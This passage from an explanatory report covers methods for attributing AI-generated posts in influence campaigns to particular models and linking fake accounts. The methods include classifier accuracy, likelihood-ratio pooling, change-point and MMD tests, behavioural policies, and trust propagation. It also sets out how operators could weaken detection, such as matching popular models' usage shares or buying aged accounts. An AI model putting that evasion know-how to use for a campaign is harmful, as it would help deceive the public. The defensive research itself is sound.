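The kind of task also affects accuracy. To test the classifier on unfamiliar prompts, Modarres and colleagues trained it on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. Average accuracy was 76%, only about six points lower than when all the sets contributed to the training. One of the sets contained five types of task, and results varied widely among them.

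| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguing a case or giving advice | 95% |
| Creative writing | 88% |
| Explaining a concept | 85% |
| Combining several source notes into one text | 39% |
| Rewriting a given passage | 36% |

It is harder to identify the model behind a rewritten passage, because the original already determines most of the content and much of the wording. A lot of campaign work is rewriting, including CopyCop's news articles and many of the Kenyan tweets. Posts that a model writes from scratch to argue for a policy should be easier to attribute, at least if they are long.

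Some models were much easier to recognize in constrained tasks than others. On texts that combined source notes, the classifier correctly identified all of Claude's and 90% of Llama's, but only 15% of GPT-4.1's. Overall accuracy was 39%, so the classifier may have been labeling many other models' texts as Claude or Llama. If so, a "Claude" label would be much weaker evidence than the 100% suggests.

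Modarres and colleagues also subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' replies to a prompt from the embedding of each reply, which removes whatever the replies share because they answer the same request. Accuracy with the resulting embeddings was 49% for rewriting and 53% for combining notes, well above the results for the usual features. An investigator can rarely make this comparison because the prompt is normally unknown. But campaigns sometimes leak one, as CopyCop did when it published its ten-point checklist, and the original news article may be easy to find. The investigator could then give the same instructions and article to each candidate model and compare the results with what the campaign published.

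Models are also harder to identify when a campaign publishes in several languages. When Modarres and colleagues trained and tested the classifier in the same language, it was 86% accurate on raw replies in Persian and 84% accurate in Chinese. When they trained it in one language and tested it in another, its accuracy was between 20% and 39%. They left out word features in the cross-language tests because a classifier cannot match English words in a Persian text.

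La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with news articles in 18 languages. The classifiers had to choose among seven models and a human author. They were scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible author and averages the results. Guessing would score 0.125. The best classifier trained on all 18 languages scored 0.93, while the best trained only on English scored 0.43. Training only on Russian gave 0.68, which the researchers attribute to Russian's rich system of word endings.

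When classifiers trained on news articles in all 18 languages were tested on social media posts, the best score was 0.24. Of the published results here, this is probably the closest to an investigator's situation, because the posts are short and the classifiers learned from a different kind of text. It does not show that social media posts are impossible to attribute, since a classifier trained on posts might do much better, and the models in the study, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are several years old.

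*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer between languages. It contains 928 books that five recent models wrote in six languages. A classifier trained on the Italian books scored 0.98 on Spanish ones and 0.81 on Chinese ones. The books' length probably explains the better transfer. They average about 59,000 words, and the classifier averages its predictions over well over a hundred passages from each, so even a weak signal in each passage adds up.

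### Close relatives and private versions

Operators who run their own models rarely use the original version. Dolphin and the Llama 3 model that CopyCop very likely used are both modified versions. Modarres and colleagues therefore also tested whether a classifier can distinguish models derived from the same original. Each test was a choice between two models, so guessing would be right half the time.

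Accuracy was between 61% and 72% for the six pairs of Llama models. The smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 were the hardest pair to tell apart. Models from different generations were often easier to tell apart than models of different sizes from the same generation. Accuracy was higher in some other families, at 79% for GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version and 94% for two versions of Mistral Small.

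Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the behavior of a larger one, called the teacher. The classifier could still tell distilled models from their teachers, with 75% accuracy for a Llama model and nearly 100% for a Mistral model.

The researchers then retuned two models, Llama and Qwen, on mathematics problems with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of adjustments to a model's weights. They varied the strength of these adjustments from 5% to 100%. The stronger the adjustments, the easier it was to tell the new version from the original. Averaged over all strengths, word features alone gave 60% accuracy for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Each version was hard to tell from the next weakest one, with 52% accuracy for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

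A modified model may therefore keep some of its family's habits while moving noticeably away from the original. If an investigator's list includes only the original, a text from the modified version might still match it, or might match a different model. The signs of Mistral that Icard and colleagues found in CopyCop's French articles could mean that the network used a second model, or that it used a modified Llama that no longer writes quite like Llama. The mathematics experiment is only a rough guide here, because propagandists would more likely retune a model on political text, which could change its wording much more.

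### Models that are not on the list

The classifiers of Modarres and colleagues always choose a model from the list, even when none of the listed models wrote the text. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the models' scores. If the three models in the earlier example score −5, −6 and −7 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the text fits all of them very badly, but the probabilities are still 67%, 24% and 9%. An investigator who sees "67% Llama" therefore can't tell whether the text resembles Llama or merely resembles the others even less.

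Modarres and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. It is a serious one when detecting campaigns, because an operator can use a model released last week or a version that nobody else has.

La Cava and colleagues found that classifiers tend to attribute uncertain texts to one or two "catch-all" models. For a classifier trained only on English and tested on other languages, the catch-all was OPT, an older open-weight model from Meta. For a classifier trained on Russian, it was a model called Eagle. The researchers think this happens because these two models have the least varied style. An investigator might therefore see dozens of accounts that appear to use the same unusual model and conclude that they are connected, when the classifier has only repeated the same mistake.

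One way to handle text from a model missing from the training data is to have the classifier give no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Greco and colleagues tested this by leaving each of five models out of training in turn and checking how well a classifier rejected the missing model's books. XLM-RoBERTa, a large neural classifier, did well on books by known models but badly on books by missing ones, scoring 1.00 and 0.33 in English and 0.96 and 0.20 in Italian. More training data made it worse at rejecting the missing models' books in three of the six languages, probably because it became too confident.

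A much simpler method, which counts short sequences of letters and words, scored at least 0.95 on missing models in five languages and 0.73 in Russian when it had 10 to 30 books from each known model. With one to five books from each, it scored 0.06 or lower in Italian and Russian.

The threshold also made the simple method worse at identifying known models. In German, its score on their books fell from 1.00 to 0.80 because it no longer attributed some books that it had previously identified correctly. A version trained on Italian books scored 0.96 on English books without the threshold and zero with it, because the threshold caused known models to be classified as unknown when they wrote in another language. For a campaign in several languages, an investigator would need samples from every candidate model in each language.

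None of these tests used short posts. A confidence threshold that works on a whole book would probably leave most 30-word posts unattributed. That is still better than attributing them to the wrong model, particularly if the investigator has many posts from the same account.

### How much a correct answer would prove

Even if an investigator knew exactly which model had written every post, two accounts' use of the same model would be weak evidence that they belong to the same campaign, because millions of unconnected people use the same few models.

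Suppose half of the people who post AI text use model A, 30% use model B and 20% use model C. Two of them chosen at random would use the same model 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If a campaign divides 30 accounts evenly among the three models, two of its accounts would use the same model only 31% of the time. An investigator who linked accounts by model would then link a pair of strangers more often than a pair of campaign accounts. If the campaign used only model A, all its accounts would match, but half of the other people posting AI text would match them too.

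Shared use of a rare model is much stronger evidence of coordination than shared use of a common one, just as sharing an obscure link is stronger evidence than sharing a front-page story. If one in a thousand people who post AI text uses a particular modified model, finding it behind 20 accounts that all praise the same minister would be hard to explain by chance. But rare or private models are also the most likely to be missing from the investigator's list of candidates. In such cases, it may be better to test whether the posts resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary AI text.

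Identifying the model that wrote a post is still useful once other evidence has linked the accounts. It could suggest which AI company to contact, or show that an operator switched models on a certain date. If linked accounts appear to use different models, that is no reason to separate them.

### Questioning a model directly

Some methods identify models far more reliably than any of those above, but they work by sending questions to the model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a color or the result of a coin flip. It used ten tasks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and repeated each one up to 30 times.

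When language models are asked to answer at random, they favor certain answers, and these preferences differ between models. In a typical case, a single answer made up 71% of a model's replies. Bruckner compared the distributions of models' answers and found the median model distinctive enough to check whether a service was running the model it advertised. When he set the cut-off so that the check rejected genuine models as often as it accepted substitutes, both errors occurred 7.3% of the time. About 120 questions were enough to keep that error rate below 11%. The method also identified a model's family correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

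An investigator who has only a campaign's posts cannot measure how a model's answers to one prompt are distributed, because the operator chose the prompts and usually published one answer to each. Asking a fake account for a random number 30 times is unrealistic because it would alert the operator. The model would also answer under the operator's instructions and persona, whereas Bruckner gave every model the same fixed instructions. Alethea's prompts to Gemini and other public models tested the candidates, not the model behind the accounts.

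Investigators can question a model directly if they can reach the service that the operator used. For example, anyone with a buyer's account at the reseller that secretly replaced Claude with another model could run Bruckner's test. In his survey, Bruckner found a similar case, in which he could not distinguish the answers of a company's own-brand flagship model from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

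## Pooling posts when an account uses several models

One short post is weak evidence of which model wrote it, but an investigator can combine the evidence from an account's many posts. In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) tested this on the easier question of whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. Their best classifier was 87.5% accurate on a single tweet, 94.2% on five and 99.2% on twenty. Each machine-written timeline came from one model, so the test did not cover accounts that use several.

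Mixing models probably does little harm to that kind of detector, because text from different companies' models has a lot in common. It does much more harm when an investigator wants to know which model an account uses, or which accounts share one. No published test appears to pool posts from accounts that mix models, so the size of the effect has to be calculated.

### How weak evidence adds up

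A likelihood ratio is how often one explanation would produce an observation, divided by how often a rival explanation would. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds in favor of the first explanation. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so many weak pieces of evidence can together lead to near certainty.

In a hypothetical case, an investigator has a classifier that names one of eight models for each post. It is right 25% of the time and picks each of the other seven models about 10.7% of the time. That accuracy is close to the 22% to 27% that Modarres and colleagues measured on 50 words of heavily altered text. The investigator suspects that an account uses only model A. The alternative is that its posts come evenly from all eight models, like a collection of unrelated AI posts.

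1. If the account uses only model A, the classifier answers "A" for 25% of its posts. For the blend, it answers "A" for 12.5%. Each "A" therefore doubles the odds.
2. Any other answer has a probability of 10.7% if the account uses only model A and 12.5% for the blend. It multiplies the odds by 6/7, or 0.857.
3. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. An "A" adds ln 2, or 0.693, and any other answer subtracts 0.154. This running total is the log-likelihood ratio.
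4. The average post adds 0.25 × 0.693 − 0.75 × 0.154, or 0.0577.
5. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or 4.605. Dividing by 0.0577 gives about 80 posts.

A direct calculation gives a consistent result. The classifier should label 20 of the 80 posts "A" and the other 60 as something else, and 2²⁰ × (6/7)⁶⁰ is about 101.

Eighty posts is only an average. Nearly one single-model account in five would get 16 or fewer "A" answers in 80 posts, leaving the odds that it uses a single model at 3.4 to 1 or worse. The calculation also assumes that the investigator started with even odds. If only one account in a hundred used a single model, the same 80 posts would bring the odds to about even.

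If the account splits its posts equally between models A and B, the classifier labels 17.9% of them "A", halfway between 25% and 10.7%, and the same share "B". Each of these labels multiplies the odds by only 1.43, and the average post adds 0.028 to the log odds. As the account uses more models, the distribution of labels gets closer to the blend's.

| Models in equal use | How often the classifier names each one | Average gain per post | Posts needed for 100 to 1 | Posts needed if the investigator doesn't know which models to test |
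|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 0.0577 | 80 | 116 |
| Two | 17.9% | 0.0283 | 163 | 281 |
| Four | 14.3% | 0.0102 | 450 | 865 |
| Eight | 12.5% | 0 | Never | Never |

The last column is more realistic. With eight possible single models, 28 possible pairs and 70 possible sets of four, one candidate may fit well by luck. To compensate, the investigator can raise the required odds from 100 to 1 to 800 to 1 for a single model, 2,800 to 1 for a pair and 7,000 to 1 for a set of four.

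In the pro-Trump network that Alethea investigated, each account posted about one short reply a day. At that pace, 80 posts take almost three months, 163 take more than five months, and 450 take about 15 months. The whole network published about 390 replies a day, so an investigator who pooled all its accounts would have 80 posts in five hours, but would need other evidence that the accounts belong together. If half of them used one model and half another, the pool would look the same as one account that used both.

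### Where the assumptions fail

Multiplying the odds from each post assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. Posts written from the same instructions tend to share quirks, so the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them. The person who used Claude to praise Kenya's energy minister, for example, requested tweets in batches of 50. If the classifier gave every post in a batch of five the same answer, those five posts would count as one, and the investigator would need 400 posts instead of 80. An investigator who treated the 80 posts as independent would report odds of 100 to 1 when the evidence supported about 2.5 to 1.

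The Twitter results may reflect the same problem. If a classifier that is right 87.5% of the time voted on each of five independent tweets, the majority would be right 98.4% of the time. Kumarage and colleagues got 94.2%. Dependence between the tweets is only one possible reason for the gap, because their classifier read the five tweets as one text instead of voting, and it had fewer timelines to train on when the timelines were longer.

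The assumption that the classifier's error rates are known is the most dangerous one, because the odds can move in the wrong direction if it fails. The multipliers of 2 and 0.857 are correct only if the classifier is right 25% of the time. If its true accuracy is below about 18.2%, the average post lowers the odds, so collecting more posts makes a single-model account look more like the blend. An accuracy of 18% is plausible, because real campaign posts are often shorter than 50 words and the operator may have edited them in ways the classifier never saw in training. An investigator who knew that the accuracy was 18% could correct the multipliers, but would need about 371 posts. At 50% accuracy, roughly what Modarres and colleagues got on whole altered replies, 11 posts would be enough.

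Real classifiers confuse some models much more than others. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to name the company behind stories, news articles and op-eds that 34 models from 11 labs had written. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no more than 35% of those from the other eight labs. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

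Patterned mistakes can help an investigator who knows the pattern. Suppose the eight models form four pairs of look-alikes, and the classifier names the right model 25% of the time, its look-alike 25% of the time, and each of the others 8.3% of the time. Separating a single-model account from the blend then takes only 32 posts. But the classifier cannot distinguish an account that uses only model A from one that alternates between A and its look-alike. An account that mixed Claude and Kimi K3 might therefore pass for a Claude account. The investigator would correctly find its style consistent but attribute about half of its posts to the wrong model.

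An even blend of eight models is an unrealistic comparison, because people do not use models equally. With the shares from the previous section's example (50% for model A, 30% for B and 20% for C), an account that uses only A is closer to the background, and telling them apart takes about 203 posts. For an account that uses only C, it takes about 74. An account can now avoid detection entirely by matching the 50, 30 and 20% shares, which takes three models instead of eight. Resembling the background protects an account, regardless of how many models it uses. The investigator therefore has to measure the background first, and it changes whenever a popular chatbot does.

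### What different kinds of mixing leave behind

If an operator gives each account its own model, the evidence about each account is as strong as before, since 80 posts still show that it uses one model. But the evidence linking the accounts to each other is weaker. If a campaign divided 30 accounts evenly among three models, an investigator who grouped accounts by style would find three groups of ten and might report three campaigns. Shared links or a shared narrative could connect the groups.

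When accounts switch models from post to post, no account has a steady style that marks it as the work of one model, and there is little to match between accounts. But if all the accounts draw on the same models in the same proportions, their collections of posts will still resemble each other, even though their individual posts don't. An account that switches models may also vary more in style than a person does, but this is weak evidence because many real people write some posts themselves and use a chatbot for others.

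When an account changes models partway through, the pattern of its posts changes too. In the eight-model example, suppose the investigator knows the date on which an account may have switched from model A to model B, and compares that possibility with the account having stayed on A. If the account did switch, each later post adds an average of 0.121 to the natural log of the odds in favor of a switch, so 38 posts are enough for odds of 100 to 1. If 20 accounts made the switch on the same day, two later posts from each would be enough.

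Finding when the author changed is harder. Kumarage and colleagues tested a method on 250 artificial timelines of 25 tweets, each begun by a person and finished by a model. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary in each tweet, and looked for the point where each feature shifted abruptly. If at least 15% of the features shifted, the method placed the change of author at the point where most of those shifts occurred. It found the exact tweet 82% of the time and came within two tweets 89% of the time. It also beat methods that first classified each tweet as human or AI and then looked for a jump, probably because classification mistakes carried over into the second step.

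Newer work applies the same idea inside a single document. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) scores every sentence and gives more weight to the more informative ones, and *LA-CPD* (2026) also divides documents into human and AI segments. *LLMTrace* (2025) supplies 79,342 training texts from 31 models, of which about 27,700 combine human and AI writing. All three concern boundaries between human and AI writing. A change from one model to another is likely to be subtler, and the 82% is weak evidence of how often an investigator would find it. The old test was also easier because its models were versions of GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo.

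Breaks are much more useful when many accounts share them. If 20 unconnected accounts each changed style once at a random time in a year, only about four of their 190 pairs would change in the same week. If one operator moved all 20 accounts to a new model at once, all 190 pairs would. The pro-Trump accounts whose leaked messages named OpenAI in May 2024 and Dolphin from June may be an example. But an AI company that updates its chatbot also changes the style of millions of unconnected users on the same day. Investigators should therefore check whether other accounts on the platform changed at the same time before treating a shared break as evidence of coordination.

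### Comparing whole groups of texts

Some methods compare two collections of posts without trying to identify the models that wrote them. These methods suit an investigator whose list of candidate models is incomplete, and they use the patterns that remain when an account switches models from post to post.

The best-known measure is maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a function, called a kernel, that scores how similar two texts are. The squared discrepancy between two groups is then

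average similarity within group X + average similarity within group Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

If the two groups came from the same source, texts from different groups are as alike as texts from the same group, and the result is close to zero. For example, if the similarity is 0.6 within X, 0.5 within Y and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. To judge whether 0.1 is large, the investigator shuffles the texts into two random groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a result at least as big.

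The discrepancy between two accounts would be near zero if both used the same model, or if both rotated through the same four models in the same proportions. The comparison therefore still works when accounts mix models in the same way, but it fails when each account uses a different model.

Text from several models makes the kernel harder to train. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained a kernel to separate human paragraphs from AI paragraphs. Standard training also teaches the kernel to treat AI texts as similar to each other. If the texts come from models with different styles, the kernel has to learn contradictory rules for what makes them alike, and those rules also interfere with how it treats human text. Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that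 rewards similarity among AI texts and kept the part that rewards it among human texts. The table shows how often each version detected a real difference after training on 1,000 paragraphs.

| Source of the AI text | Standard training | Training for several models |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 92% |
| ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models | 62% | 80% |
| ChatGPT, a GPT-Neo model and a small GPT-3-style model | 78% | 86% |
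| ChatGPT and two GPT-Neo models | 63% | 80% |

More training data also helped. With ChatGPT and one GPT-Neo model, the standard version's result rose from 74% to 86% when the researchers trained it on 3,100 paragraphs. On models missing from the training data, the new version detected 60% to 78% of differences, while the standard one detected 32% to 51%.

The ChatGPT texts are from its first months, and the other models are older or weaker. More importantly, the test measures whether a group of texts differs from human writing. An investigator linking accounts would have to compare two groups of AI text and decide whether they are alike because the accounts share an operator or because different operators use the same chatbot.

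Later methods compare texts in other ways. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) proposes an alternative statistic to maximum mean discrepancy and compares the two in simulations. *ASK-NN* (2026) uses each text's nearest neighbors, with human and AI writing as real-world test data. *You've Changed* (2025) compares feature distributions in two batches of output to detect that a company has changed the model behind its service, a problem close to dating a switch. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy to train a detector to ignore differences between models rather than find them, so that it can recognize AI text from any of them.

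*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) tested sets of samples from more than one model. It introduces Anubis, a tool for deciding whether most of a set came from one suspect model. Anubis sorts the samples by the probability the suspect model assigns to each, then checks whether the pattern matches fresh samples from that model. The test used 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the researchers collected 2,000 solutions from Stable Code and replaced between 0% and 90% of them with solutions from a suspect model, either DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma.

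Anubis distinguished sets in which the suspect model generated at least 90% of the samples from sets in which it generated at most 30%, with an AUC above 0.9. Performance fell as the two shares got closer. With 1,000 samples, the tool was still about 80% reliable. These results do not transfer well to social media because the samples were computer code and all 2,000 answered the same question, whereas an account publishes one answer to each of many questions. Anubis also needs the suspect model's probabilities for each text, which are available for open-weight models but from only some commercial services.

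### Estimating the shares of different models

An investigator can estimate how much of a collection each model wrote without deciding which model wrote any single post. In the eight-model example, the classifier labels 25% of model A's posts and 10.7% of all other posts as "A". If s is the share of the collection labeled "A", the estimated share written by model A is 7s − 0.75. For example, if the classifier labels 17.9% of the posts "A", the estimate is 50%.

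The estimate is imprecise for small collections because the formula multiplies every random fluctuation by seven. The standard error is about ±27 percentage points with 100 posts from one account, and ±6 with 2,000 posts, which the network that Alethea found would produce in about five days. Shares are therefore more reliable for clusters than for single accounts. Two clusters with the same unusual proportions, say 70% from a rare modified model and 30% from GPT, would be worth a closer look.

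*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) used this idea to estimate how many peer reviews at AI conferences were AI-written. It treats the reviews as a mix of human and AI text and finds the proportions that best explain how often particular adjectives appear. The estimate depends on the reference texts. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate for scientific abstracts twice, once with a single reference for everyone and once with references from the same country and field. Someone studying a campaign would similarly want ordinary posts on the same topic and in the same language as a reference.

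To separate the contributions of several models, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models rewrite 2,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. For each of 2,741 common words, they recorded how much more or less often each model used the word than people did. They then compared the word's frequency in real abstracts with the frequency its trend before 2022 predicted, and looked for the mix of human and model writing that best reproduced the changes across all the words.

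The estimates were plausible, with the AI share close to zero before October 2022 and the share resembling GPT-3.5 rising and later falling. But nobody knows the true shares, so the researchers could not measure the error for each model. When they used only 126 very common words such as "the" and "of", the estimates fluctuated more.

The researchers estimated model shares partly because classifying single abstracts worked badly. A classifier choosing among recent models from the four families was about 60% accurate, and classifiers mistook 20% or more of real abstracts for AI text. An estimate over thousands of abstracts can tolerate such mistakes if they are stable. But it requires a list of models, and text from an unlisted model will inflate the shares of the models it resembles.

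### Checking for one author behind several accounts

Authorship researchers have spent years studying cases where one person runs several accounts. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) defines a sockpuppet as an account whose user runs another account at the same time. It treats a banned user who returns under a new name as a separate problem, and notes that human-like AI text is making accounts run by people harder to distinguish from accounts run by software.

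Related methods group texts by style without a list of authors. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), an annual competition in text forensics introduced such a task in 2016, when teams had to identify a document's authors and group its passages by author. Since 2020 the task has largely been to find changes of style between paragraphs. In 2023 and 2024 the organizers controlled for changes of topic, which alter the vocabulary even when the author stays the same. Grouping accounts by style may likewise group people who discuss the same things. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes BotHash, which searches for accounts with similar profiles to tell bots from people, even when the bots use advanced language models. This can show that an account is a bot, but not who runs it.

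When a model writes the posts, the result of a same-author check depends more on the model and its instructions than on the operator. An operator who drafts posts and has models reword them may be easier to trace. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting human text with AI only partly prevents leading models from identifying its author, so some of a person's writing habits may remain whichever model does the rewording.

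Given only the unaltered text of a comment, Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The models apparently do this by recalling text from their training data. Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts that had never posted in a subreddit before, and it named fewer than 2% of the authors it labeled as unknown. A persona that an operator invented last month has no earlier posts for the models to recall. The people most exposed to this technique are long-standing anonymous users, most of whom have nothing to do with any campaign.

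## Account behavior, network position and infrastructure

Changing the model behind an account changes its writing style, but does not by itself change the operator's decisions about when to create the account, whom it replies to, which accounts it promotes, and which devices and payment cards it uses. Platforms rely heavily on these signals, which have identified fake accounts better than text has in published tests. However, most of the evidence comes from detected campaigns that people ran by hand. AI agents that run accounts from end to end could make the accounts' behavior less distinctive, though they still need accounts, devices and internet connections.

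### An account as a sequence of choices

A behavioral detector records the sequence of an account's actions and mostly ignores what the account writes. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (2023) applied this approach to the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election. The researchers trained a neural network on sequences of each account's sharing activity and the reactions it got from other users, without any text. The network labeled each sequence as typical of an organic user or of a "troll", meaning an account that works for a state campaign. Each account's "Troll Score" combined the labels of its sequences. The AUC was close to 0.99 for classifying single sequences but 0.91 for classifying accounts, which is the task investigators face.

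A newer study, *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026), covers the same Russian organization, the Internet Research Agency, on Reddit. It compared 99 of the agency's accounts with 11,965 organic users, using more than 38 million recorded steps from 2015 to 2018. Reddit had named 944 suspicious accounts, but the researchers could retrieve no activity for 797 of them, and another 48 had fewer than ten interactions.

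Their model treats an account as making one choice after another. At each step, the account is in one of 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees with it. It then takes one of six actions: start a thread, comment directly on somebody's post, write a reply that agrees, disagrees or is neutral, or wait for a reply. The account's "policy" is how often it picks each action in each situation:

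share = times it took the action in that situation / times it was in that situation

For example, suppose two accounts have each received 20 replies that disagreed with them.

| What the account did next | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started a new thread | 15 times (75%) | 1 time (5%) |
| Waited for another reply | 3 times (15%) | 6 times (30%) |
| Replied and disagreed | 2 times (10%) | 13 times (65%) |

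Account 1 is broadcasting, while account 2 is arguing with people. A full policy has 72 of these shares (12 × 6), and a classifier learns which combinations are typical of trolls. The researchers also tried two more elaborate ways of estimating a policy. One trains a program to imitate the account until another program can't tell the imitation from the real account, and the other infers the account's apparent goals.

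The imitation method did best on complete histories, with a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used embeddings of the same accounts' posts. The gap was much larger when the detectors saw only an account's first few actions. The table compares the simple counting method with the text classifier.

| Actions observed | Behavior | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
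| Complete history | 93.9% | 91.2% |

Three actions were often enough because the trolls tended to open with several new threads in quick succession, whereas new organic users usually replied to existing discussions. The trolls also posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for organic users, and were more likely to go silent for over three days, although the classifier did not use this timing directly.

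The method still depends partly on text, because Schneider and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a reply agrees or disagrees. That should matter little when a campaign mixes models, since two models told to attack a politician would both write hostile replies.

The 94.9% comes from tests that each used equal numbers of trolls and organic users, so it doesn't show how precise the classifier would be when trolls are rare. If the classifier wrongly labeled 5% of each group and someone ran it on everyone in the study, it would catch about 94 of the 99 trolls and wrongly flag about 600 organic users, for a precision of about 14%. Precision would be far lower across all of Reddit.

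The trolls were also fairly uniform. Fifty of them mostly started threads, 31 mostly commented directly on posts, and the other 18 behaved more like organic users, though they still started far more threads than organic users do. Very few wrote many replies within a discussion. The classifier consistently missed three accounts, all of which mostly replied to other people. Schneider and colleagues found no clear signs of state influence in those accounts' posts. They might have been cover accounts, or Reddit might have flagged them by mistake or based on unpublished technical records.

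A detector trained on old Russian accounts may miss newer networks that behave differently. The pro-Trump network that Alethea found in 2025 posted only replies, so a classifier that had learned to look for thread-starters might well have missed it. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling inflates many bot-detection scores, and that researchers should train on older data and test on newer, or train on one platform and test on another. Schneider and colleagues did neither, since all their trolls came from one organization on one platform.

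They also tested noisier behavior by replacing 40% of an account's actions with random ones, and the simple counting method still scored 90.9%. To simulate hijacked accounts, they generated some of an account's actions from an organic user's policy and the rest from a troll's. With 10% organic actions, the behavioral detector scored 90.1% and the text detector 88.1%. At 50%, the two scored about the same, and the behavioral scores varied much more between runs. An operator who buys real people's old accounts therefore weakens both detectors.

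Simpler signals, such as an account's history, can work just as well. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) used account history to classify 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The AUC was 0.977 with history alone, 0.830 with text alone and 0.981 with both. Rewriting the bots' tweets to look more human lowered the text detector's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. The history detector's AUC necessarily stayed the same, because rewriting a tweet doesn't change the account's history. This confirms that history signals survive a change of model, but the test didn't measure how well they would work if operators deliberately changed the histories too.

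### Whom the accounts promote

Many campaigns have a few main accounts that carry the message and many supporting accounts that make the main ones look popular. One Israeli operation called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta found that the operation targeted France, Togo, Iran and several other countries, using the same tactics in each. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts.

The supporting accounts tailored their comments to each post, so comparing the text would have helped little. But the comments still had to appear under the main accounts' posts. An investigator can measure what share of each account's comments go to the same few targets and check who else comments there. A singer's fans would also show this pattern, so the investigator needs other evidence, such as whether the accounts ever comment on anything else. The operator would still find this signal hard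 to remove, because the supporting accounts exist to boost the main ones.

Friendships provide another clue. An operator can connect fake accounts to each other for free, but has to persuade real people to accept them. Methods such as SybilRank, which Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, cite as an important predecessor of Google's system, exploit this difference:

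1. Give some trust to a few accounts that are known to be genuine.
2. Have every account divide its trust equally among its friends.
3. Repeat this a small number of times, so that trust spreads through the genuine accounts but has little time to leak elsewhere.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends, and investigate the accounts with the lowest results.

One detection method spreads trust from known real accounts through friendships. If 1,000 fake accounts have 50,000 friendships among themselves but only 100 with real people, very little trust reaches them, however convincing their posts are. The method works poorly if the fake accounts befriend many real people. Language models could help them do that, since an agent can chat with thousands of people, so a better model might weaken this signal more than a mixture of models would. The method also needs mutual friendships,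 which platforms such as TikTok and Reddit rely on less than Facebook does.

### Creation dates, devices and payments

Operators who need hundreds of accounts usually create or buy them in bulk. Suppose an investigator has 400 suspicious accounts. If people had opened them independently at random times over ten years, about 22 of the 79,800 possible pairs would share a creation date. If somebody had opened them in batches of 40 on ten different days, 7,800 pairs would share one. Real sign-ups are uneven, since a news event or a rival platform's collapse can bring in millions of people in a week. The investigator should therefore compare the creation dates with the platform's overall sign-ups on those days.

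Accounts that have never done anything are harder to detect. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that somebody in Pakistan had mass-produced, apparently to sell or use later. Most were dormant, and Meta acknowledges that its usual behavioral classifiers have nothing to analyze in such accounts. It found them partly through unusual registration details and partly through their names, which a program had apparently generated with no regard for how Hindi works. Meta compared one name to calling somebody "SSSSS KKKKK" in English. A language model could easily produce ordinary Hindi names, so that clue may not last, but the registration details don't depend on writing ability.

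Shared devices can link accounts that look unrelated. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria. The posts contained coded strings that probably tracked the campaign's results, like the codes marketers use. An operator running half a million accounts needs some way to keep track of them, and that tracking leaves a trace the accounts share.

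Shared infrastructure needs the same weighting as shared links. In a population of one million accounts, a phone that 40 of them have used gets a weight of ln(1,000,000/40), or 10.1. A mobile company's internet address that 50,000 of them have used gets ln(1,000,000/50,000), or 3.0, because sharing it mostly means two people have the same phone company. Families, schools and internet cafés also share devices, so even a shared phone is a reason to investigate, not proof of coordination.

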